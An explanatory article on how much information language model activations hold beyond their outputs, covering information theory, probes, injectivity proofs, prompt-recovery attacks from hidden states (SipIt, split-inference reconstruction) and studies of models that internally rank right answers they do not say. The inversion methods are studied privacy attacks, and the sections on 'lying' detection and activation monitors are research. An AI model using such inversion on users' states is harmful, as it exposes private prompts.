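# What a language model's internal activations retain that its outputs discard

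## Where information can be lost between hidden state and answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes thousands of numbers at every position in the text and every layer of the network. Researchers call the vector of these numbers at one position and one layer an activation, or hidden state. The user sees the chosen tokens but not the activations.

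Researchers disagree about how much information is lost between a model's hidden state and its answer. Some have evidence that activations preserve the entire prompt. Others have found models whose activations separate true statements from false ones better than the models' own answers do. Critics reply that most of this supposedly hidden knowledge is still present in the model's next-token probabilities, and sceptics suspect that the tools for reading activations add some of the information they appear to find. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about different uses of the words "information", "lost" and "output", which a single worked example is enough to distinguish.

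### One token through a transformer

Suppose a user types "hi!! my teacher gave us this for homework, whats 27 + 31?" and the model replies "58". Most adults would guess from the message that a child wrote it, but nobody could guess that from the reply.

Software first cuts the message into tokens and looks each one up in a table that holds one vector, the token embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. In a mid-sized model that vector has 4,096 numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at a token position to which each layer adds its result. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in material from earlier positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position alone. Both add to the stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context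 to Build Predictions*, the last vector at a position is therefore a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

At the last token of the homework message, the stream starts as the embedding of a question mark. By the top layer, it must hold the information the model needs to output "58". Attention has brought in the two numbers and may also have brought in traces of "teacher", "homework" and the missing apostrophe.

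The model then multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each vocabulary token, to get the logits, one score per token. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The software takes the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again from that token's embedding. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in language models, points out that this selection discards whatever the vector represented beyond the chosen token, including any real doubt between several continuations.

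The model can still use some information that its answer leaves out, because its attention blocks consult a store of earlier results, the key-value cache, whenever they process a new token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a state from layer 12 can be read only by layers above 12, and that the top layer's output never enters the cache. They trained billion-parameter models that feed this output back in alongside the chosen token. These models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, so the top layer's output seems to hold information that a model can learn to use. In the example of the child, someone who reads "58" can't see the model's guess about age at that step, but a follow-up question such as "how old do you think I am?" could still bring it out.

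### Storage is a ceiling

Models commonly store each number in 16 bits, so a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000) bits, or just under 17, so the vector takes up about 3,900 times as many bits as the token can carry. The limit per token changes little with vocabulary size, and *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) also gives about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a vector of 2,560 numbers and gets a ratio of about 2,700 to 1.

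Both figures are maxima, so they do not show that well over 99.9 percent of the information in the hidden state is lost at every token. A token carries 17 bits only if all tokens are equally likely, and an observer who already expects "58" learns almost nothing from seeing it. The 65,536 bits are the hidden state's capacity, and it may hold much less information than that.

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a formula for a vector's capacity, the most information it can hold. The formula multiplies the number of coordinates that vary independently by the base-2 logarithm of the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. If only 1,000 of the 4,096 coordinates varied independently, with 16 distinguishable values each, the capacity would drop to 4,000 bits.

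In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model, put one adjustable vector in front of its input and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the longest text they recovered was 1,568 tokens. Much of that text was ordinary prose that the model could partly predict without the vector, so the vector itself contributed about 4,900 bits, some 7 percent of its nominal size. They deliberately searched for a vector that stores one text, whereas nothing in ordinary use pushes an activation towards that goal.

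The amount of information in a hidden state also varies, even though the state's size is fixed. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of hidden states, roughly the number of bits needed to tell them apart, in a small Llama model after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens of text. At each layer, the entropy grew with the length of the text and then levelled off. The estimates come from a second trained network, whose limits may partly explain the plateau.

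### What each output channel can show

Information theory has a rule for chains of this kind. The mutual information between two things, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. According to the data-processing inequality, whatever someone computes from B alone cannot hold more information about A than B did. For the chain from prompt to state to logits to token, this gives

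I(age; prompt) ≥ I(age; state) ≥ I(age; logits) ≥ I(age; token)

A random draw at the last step does not upset the order, since the draw has no connection with the user.

The data processing inequality applies here only if "state" means the final vector or all the activations taken together. It does not apply to a single vector from a middle layer, because later layers add information from other positions, and the logits may therefore contain information that the vector lacked. When a researcher finds more information in a middle layer than in the logits, that is an empirical result that the inequality did not guarantee.

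The inequality allows information to be lost at every step but does not determine how much. In principle, little is lost between the final vector and the logits. The unembedding matrix turns 4,096 numbers into about 128,000, and anyone who has the matrix and all the logits can normally solve for the vector. The child's age can be lost earlier, if the upper layers never carry it into the final vector, or later, when the 128,000 logits are reduced to one token.

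So whether the age "reaches the output" depends on the output channel, meaning what an observer is allowed to see.

| Output channel | What the observer gets | What may remain of the user's age |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted text | "58" | Nothing, if children and adults get the same reply |
| Top few probabilities | Perhaps the five likeliest tokens | A trace, if a child's wording lifts an opening like "Great" into the five |
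| All probabilities | About 128,000 numbers | Any shift in the words the model would favour, however unlikely those words are |

The channels can overlap. An observer who can send the same prompt thousands of times can estimate the larger token probabilities from the text alone, if the software samples tokens at random. A long reply can also carry far more information than a number, up to 17 bits per token.

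When software must choose between the tokens YES and NO, the answer depends only on whether the logit of YES minus the logit of NO is above or below zero. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) call this difference the margin. A small model in their tests answered YES every time, although its margins still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well. The answers therefore lost information about validity that was still present in the logits.

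*It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender bias, describes a real case similar to the homework example. The prompts ended with a man's or a woman's name. A classifier reading the activations of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters found a weak signal of the name's gender, identifying it correctly at best 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet the names had no effect on the model's outputs.

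### Why the activations seem to add nothing

The same inequality applies to the first step of the chain, from prompt to activations. The model computes its activations from the prompt and its weights by fixed arithmetic, so anyone who has both can recompute them. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the activations therefore add no information to the prompt, which raises the question of why anyone would study them.

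*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) challenges researchers who were looking for grammar inside BERT, an earlier language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The paper assumes that no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is close to what later proofs of input preservation set out to establish. The sentence can then be recovered from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The paper concludes that, when information is defined this way, searching BERT for information about grammar makes no sense. It adds that a model might make grammar easier to extract, and urges researchers to find a rigorous measure of ease.

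Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. Their example is a pile of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For every actual reader they are noise. The remedy is to state who is reading. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader, for instance all linear classifiers. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any method f in V can reach, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer:

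Hᵥ(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The usable information is the drop in uncertainty that X brings:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Suppose half of all users are children. Without any evidence, the best prediction is fifty-fifty, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on the activations always gives the true group a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty falls to 0.15 bits, so the activations contain 0.85 bits of information about age that a linear classifier can use. The same kind of classifier might extract almost none from the raw character codes of the message.

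If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information and the puzzle returns. If V is more limited, processing can increase usable information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Conditional probing* with a scheme that gives every sentence its own serial number. The serial numbers have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors do, but they are useless when V is limited.

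Xu and colleagues wrote that computation can "create" usable information in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, which doesn't violate the inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem outside language models, citing AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and its own practice. By Shannon's measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, a paradox that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues also resolve by limiting the observer's computing power.

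Whether activations hold more information than the prompt depends on what reads them. A low-compute linear monitor may extract information from the activations that it could never extract from the text. A monitor that can rerun the whole model on the prompt can reproduce the activations itself, so being given them only saves it some computation.

### Probes and AUC

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. A linear probe for age multiplies each of the 4,096 activation values by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers train the probe by adjusting these weights on activations whose labels they already know.

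In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from the residual stream of a Llama 2 chat model. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given kind, including 4,000 for age. They appended the words "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They trained the probes on 80 percent of the conversations and tested them on the rest, where the age probe was 98 percent accurate at the best layer.

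The held-out test matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. A random split is still a weak test, since similar conversations land on both sides. Villuri and colleagues used a stricter test, with logic problems in 30 structures. They trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off score the researcher chooses to separate "child" from "adult". AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If a probe gives three children 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three adults 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the child scores higher in eight of the nine child-adult pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that answers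 YES to everything can still have a margin with an AUC near 1, because AUC depends only on how the margin ranks the cases and ignores the cut-off for answering YES.

### Input information and derived information

A probe that reads a user's age from activations with 98 percent accuracy may only be detecting what is already obvious from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on Chen's conversations with a classifier that counted short runs of text and used no activations. It scored between 92 and 98 percent on the four attributes, and the published probes did no better, within the margin of error. The attributes were easy to detect from the text because the users were invented and their lines were written to reveal them.

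The same probe score can come from input information, which repeats what was in the prompt, such as the word "homework", or from derived information, which the model worked out, such as the sum 58 or the conclusion that the user is a child. If a vector kept only the wording, a probe could still learn to link "homework" to "child", even if the model had not made that inference. Chen and colleagues took rising accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probe was detecting more than raw text. The rise fits that explanation, but it would also appear if attention needed several layers to bring the wording to the last position. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

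Garg's remedy is to place every score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In models trained on move lists from the board game Othello, what a linear probe can recover depends on how the squares are labelled. A baseline that used who placed each disc but ignored later flips got 80 percent of squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares reached 74 percent, which is no evidence that the model tracks the flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99 percent, against a baseline of 81 percent. Information about who placed each disc cannot explain that score. The model had computed the effect of the flips, which the move list does not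 record.

Hewitt and colleagues measure the same difference by training one probe on the simple features alone and another on those features together with the activation, then subtracting the first score from the second. For the homework message, the simple features would be its words. If a probe could identify the child no better from the activation than from the words "teacher" and "homework", the activation would still hold plenty of information about age from the input, but the test would provide no evidence that the model had drawn a conclusion from it.

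## The case that hidden states keep the whole input

A hidden state has lost part of a prompt only if some other prompt would have produced exactly the same state. Two prompts collide if they produce the same state, and a model is injective if no two prompts collide. In an injective model, the hidden state identifies the exact prompt, including its punctuation.

Some parts of a transformer can turn different vectors into the same one. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside every layer, subtracts each vector's mean, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) become identical. Attention averages vectors from several positions, and many sets of vectors have the same average. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that these examples are misleading evidence that a language model merges different inputs, because they concern arbitrary vectors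 and the model receives only lists of tokens. The number of possible lists up to a given length is finite, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for a separate point for each list.

Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chatbots, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose someone draws the weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and trains the model for any finite number of steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length,

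s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where θ stands for the trained weights and r for the final vector at the last token. In the homework example, deleting an exclamation mark after "hi" would change the final vector at the closing question mark, even if the model still answered "58".

### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the weights as the variable. Let

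h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their final vectors. The prompts collide for exactly those weights at which h is zero.

The function h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and adding, multiplying or nesting such functions preserves it, as does dividing by one that is never zero. A transformer consists of such operations: matrix products, the exponentials in softmax, smooth functions such as GELU in the MLPs, and division in layer normalisation, where a small constant keeps the divisor away from zero.

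A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set that takes up no volume. If the function had only two weights, its zeros would form curves or scattered points on a plane, and a point picked at random from the plane would have no chance of being one of them.

One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens or differ in length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the attention blocks and MLPs. The last state is then the last token's embedding plus a position vector, and they choose values that make the two sums differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head, a unit within an attention block, to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy its token into the last position. Each pair of prompts therefore collides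 only on a set of weights with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and random starting weights avoid it with probability one.

Training by gradient descent keeps the probability that the weights land on the collision set at zero. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. The Jacobian determinant of this map gives the factor by which the step expands or shrinks small volumes. This determinant is also real-analytic and is not zero everywhere, so it can vanish only on a set of measure zero. Outside that set, a step can stretch and bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it into a set with zero volume. The first step therefore keeps the probability at zero, and the same argument covers every later step, whichever training examples it uses.

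Most exceptions are artificial. If someone gives two vocabulary tokens the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing. A network's design can also force a collision. The model in the proof adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, whereas Llama models mark positions by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights. Without a start token, a Llama model would give the same last state to a token repeated twice and to that token repeated five times, whatever the model's weights, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Software normally places a start token before the prompt, which removes this collision.

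Von Strauss showed in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) that the reasoning also applies to each layer separately. At a given layer, either no choice of weights gives every prompt a different hidden state, or almost every choice does. The guarantee for training covers an idealised process in which weights are exact real numbers. Actual training rounds weights to a limited number of digits and often clips large gradients, and von Strauss notes that the proof covers neither practice.

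### Billions of pairs without a collision

The theorem guarantees that two states differ but sets no minimum distance, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They set the collision threshold at a distance of 0.000001, and no pair in any of six models came that close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.129 apart at the middle layer. For the final layer, the paper gives two different minima, 0.620 and 1.274. The closest pairs at that layer were almost identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in their final line breaks.

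A random sample could miss the hardest cases, so the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. For the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, they compared about 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions.

Another of their tests shows what the emitted token discards. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The next token was "dog" every time, but the two closest final states in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.2 apart, so the vector behind the word was different for every passage. Someone who saw only "dog" could learn nothing about the passage before it.

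### Rebuilding the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and one layer's states at every position of the prompt. It relies on each state depending only on its own token and the tokens before it.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "cat", "sat" and "mat", the secret prompt is "cat sat", and an eavesdropper has captured the prompt's two hidden states from layer 12.

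1. The eavesdropper runs the model on "cat", on "sat" and on "mat", and compares each layer-12 state with the first captured state. Only "cat" matches.
2. The eavesdropper keeps "cat" as the prefix, runs the model on "cat cat", "cat sat" and "cat mat", and compares the states at the second position with the second captured state. Only "cat sat" matches.

Each additional token in the prompt adds one round. The number of tests is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size, which is six in this example. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the maximum is about a million tests, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

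SipIt rarely needs the maximum number of tries, because it uses the size and direction of the mismatch to choose which token to try next. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it tried only about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per position. It still recovers the correct token when the captured states contain errors, as long as the errors are less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

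On GPT-2 Small, SipIt exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of these prompts were random strings of tokens, and random strings took less time than real sentences in a further test. SipIt therefore doesn't depend on guessing plausible text. It accepts a token only when rerunning the model reproduces the captured state.

Having the states at every position makes the task much easier, because the search has already recovered the earlier tokens and has to find only one new token from each state. Before the first layer, a state is little more than the token's embedding, so a table lookup would do. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the input from it to future work.

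*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) also reported nearly perfect recovery of prompts from the hidden states of several models with public weights. The method still worked against defences that shuffled the states or added noise.

When such a search fails, the state may still contain the missing token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a gradient-based method on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. At each position, they adjusted a free vector until the model's state came close to the captured one, then tested the real tokens nearest to that vector. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9 percent of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5 percent of 200 prompts. On a shared set of 100 prompts, the second setting reached 96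 percent and took 30.6 seconds per token, while SipIt reached 100 percent and took 0.65 seconds per token.

Słowikowski and Majewski's reconstruction errors fell mostly on common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie so close together that a small inaccuracy selects the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits caused few errors. Mistakes were also easy to detect without the original prompt. When the researchers fed the recovered tokens back through the model, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for prompts with an error than for perfect ones.

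### Deep layers and long prompts

Some services split a model between a user's device, which runs the first layers, and a server, which runs the rest. The server receives hidden states instead of text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the server could reconstruct the text from the hidden states of deep layers. Unlike SipIt, its method searches for all the tokens at once. It adjusts artificial embeddings for the whole prompt until they produce hidden states that match the ones the server received, then picks the real tokens with the nearest embeddings.

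The test of the method used 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, given to a Llama 2 model with 32 layers. F1 in the table combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the method recovered. A perfect score is 100.

| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

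Exact recoveries fall with depth, but this may reflect failures of the search rather than a loss of information about the prompt. F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, yet the model computes the layer 24 states from the layer 16 states and its weights, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot hold more information about the prompt. The higher score must come from the search, which stopped improving sooner at layer 16. The search may also explain the poor result at layer 32, since SipIt recovered every prompt from the last layer of the much smaller GPT-2.

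Dong and colleagues found long prompts harder to recover exactly, but they still recovered most of the tokens. They reconstructed a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.9. Their reconstructions of long prompts to that model all contained errors, but some of the wrong tokens were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, was easier to invert. In one set of long coding prompts, they recovered 64 percent exactly from its middle layer.

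Someone without the model's weights can train a second network to translate hidden states into text. Dong and colleagues trained one that recovered the exact text of 61 percent of short prompts that resembled its training data, and 13 percent of longer prompts from a different collection.

### Distinct states can be hard to read

Like the messages in cipher that Xu and colleagues described, two vectors can differ without any practical reader being able to use the difference.

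Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, accepts that practically every model gives each text in a finite collection its own vector. But Badger calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computing, about 24 hours on one H100 chip. The last vector of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did badly by that standard. A trained decoder recovered 34.8 percent of the tokens from 16-token texts and 5.3 percent from 512-token texts.

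Some states are so close together that the model can't use the difference. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain different prompts can produce last-token states that are arbitrarily close together, and that the low-precision numbers common in today's models make the problem worse. The model then has to respond to both prompts in the same way, which causes errors in tasks such as counting and copying. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, because the states are still distinct.

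To see when rounding closes these gaps, von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the model had computed them. No prompts in the sample collided at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used a single scale for each layer, so a few extreme values may have made it coarser than necessary. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, but their method left the activations at a finer precision.

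### How many prompts one vector can separate

With 16 bits per number, some collisions in a single vector are unavoidable once prompts are long enough. A vector of 4,096 numbers then has 65,536 bits and can take at most 2^65,536 different values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000ⁿ strings of n tokens, or about 2^(16.97n). Every string can have its own vector only if

16.97n ≤ 65,536, and therefore n ≤ 3,862

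Among strings of 3,863 tokens, some must share a vector, whatever the weights. The theorem avoids this limit only because it uses real numbers, which have unlimited digits. To give every string of 100,000 tokens its own vector, each vector would need about 1.7 million bits, about 26 times as many as it has.

This count includes every possible string of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. Ordinary text needs fewer bits because earlier words make later ones partly predictable. Badger trained small models whose prediction errors are equivalent to about 4 bits per token. At that rate, 65,536 bits would be enough to tell apart typical texts of about 16,000 tokens.

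That figure is rough. Badger's models used a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens, so each token covers less text, while larger models predict text better. The figure also holds only if the vector uses all its bits. Kuratov and colleagues packed about 4,900 bits into one vector, which would cover only about 1,200 tokens at that rate.

The limit for one vector does not apply to the states at all positions taken together, because the number of states grows with the prompt. The 4,112-token medical query produced 4,112 vectors, and each had to encode only one new token.

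### A state can keep the prompt without interpreting it

The theorem covers only information in the input. It holds even for an untrained model with random weights, which cannot add 27 and 31 or tell a child from an adult. In theory, that model's final vector would identify the homework message as uniquely as a trained model's would. Injectivity is therefore not evidence that a trained model has worked out the user's age or reached any other conclusion.

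Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, it is not because information is missing. This is true of the prompt's wording if the hidden states have unlimited precision and whoever decodes them has unlimited computing power. But a probe for whether a statement is true may fail because the model never computed whether it is true, even if its hidden state preserves every word of the statement.

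## The case that models know more than their answers show

The claim that a language model can hold a right answer internally and still give a wrong one began with experiments on models far weaker than today's. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave models each yes-or-no question twice, once with "yes" attached and once with "no". Without using any labels, they searched the activations for a direction that marked one version as true and the other as false. Averaged over five models, this direction gave the right answer 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own outputs after correcting for their bias toward one answer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small network on activations from true and false statements about five topics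 and tested it on a sixth. For one model, the network averaged 71 percent accuracy, compared with about 54 percent when the model was given a few examples and asked directly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe of the model's activations to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong.

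These experiments looked for derived information, a verdict on whether something is true, but did not establish what the probes had detected. If a model represents its own uncertainty, a probe can flag an answer as probably wrong even when the model's activations contain no trace of the right one. Orgad and colleagues also found that when a probe trained on one kind of task was tested on another, it rarely did better than a score computed from the output logits, which is evidence against a single internal signal for truth.

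### Knowledge as the ability to rank answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, dealt with the problem of uncertainty by comparing different answers to the same question. Their definition starts from a score S(q, a), which is any number computed from the model that rates answer a to question q. They pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer b and count how often the correct one scores higher:

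K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

If K is 1, every correct answer to a question outranks every wrong one, which is called full knowledge. The complete definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question. K resembles AUC, but researchers usually compute AUC across a whole set of questions, where a score can do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. That doesn't raise K, because K only compares answers to the same question.

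An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. Their internal score comes from a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state after it has processed both the question and the answer.

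One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The scores come from Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
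| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. P(True) does better, but it gives the correct "Volvo Buses" and the wrong "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie does not count as correct. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

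A probe can reach a K of 1 without assigning high probabilities. Here it gave none of the six answers a probability above one half, so it would have rejected them all if used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cut-off. Its probabilities for "Volvo" and "BMW Group" differed by only 0.015.

### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts

The full study covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B and about 1,700 questions, which asked whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these kinds of questions because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model grade them. The reference answer was missing from the sample for 64 percent of questions, and in those cases they added it to the candidates.

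The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 percent, equivalent to an increase from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score in every combination and the main reason Llama's gap was small. Models can therefore recognise some answers they would rarely generate, and part of that ability is visible without access to activations.

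For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. If an answer had a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in each attempt, it would be absent from all 1,000 only about one time in 20, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that. The figure was 7.2 percent under a stricter test, which required that the samples contain no correct answer in any wording and that the reference answer's generation probability be below 1 percent.

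These percentages compare the probe only with generation. P(True) may have ranked some of the same answers first. If so, an observer could have identified those answers from the model's probabilities, even though they were missing from its text.

Azaria and Mitchell described one way a model can produce a statement that it would itself classify as false. The model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, although Pluto is one of the two largest. Short answers give fewer chances for this error, but the first token can still commit the model to the wrong name. Once it has written "BMW", it cannot change the answer to "Volvo".

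Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples:

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer, taking the likeliest token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer in the sample | 22.0% |
| Answer with the highest generation probability | 22.3% |
| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added to the sample | 32.0% |
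| Perfect choice from the sample | 44.3% |

The probe raised accuracy from 21.2 percent for the ordinary answer to 23.7 percent, a relative improvement of 12 percent. Choosing by generation probability, which requires no activations, reached 22.3 percent, nearly half of that gain. The further rise to 32.0 percent comes from right answers that the probe would have picked if the model had generated them.

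In the table, the samples contained a correct answer for 44.3 percent of questions, but the probe chose one for only 23.7 percent. Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet its accuracy rose only from 22.7 to 23.7 percent. K counts every pair of answers, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so a large gap in K may bring little practical benefit.

### What the labels and the choice of scores may add

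Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 questions, which were of the same four types as the test questions. They removed overlaps between the two sets, so the probe could not have memorised the test answers. But it could have learned how right answers to these types of question tend to differ from wrong ones, for example in how complete or well formed a name is. The external scores had no such training, which may explain some of the 40 percent gap. The amount of training data seems to matter little, since a probe trained on half as many questions did almost as well.

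The choice of training questions also affects what a probe learns. If researchers label a model's answers to all kinds of questions, the right answers come mostly from topics the model knows and the wrong ones from topics it doesn't. A probe could then learn to detect whether the model knows the topic, without being able to tell which answer is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states in general mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true. To avoid training a probe that only detects familiar topics, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly, then sampled more randomly until it also gave a wrong answer.

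This solution may have taught the probe to favour answers to which the model assigns a high probability, because every right answer in the training set was the model's ordinary answer and every wrong one came from more random sampling. Such a bias could raise the probe's score on many questions. But it cannot explain the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts, because the model gave those a very low probability and the bias would have ranked them lower.

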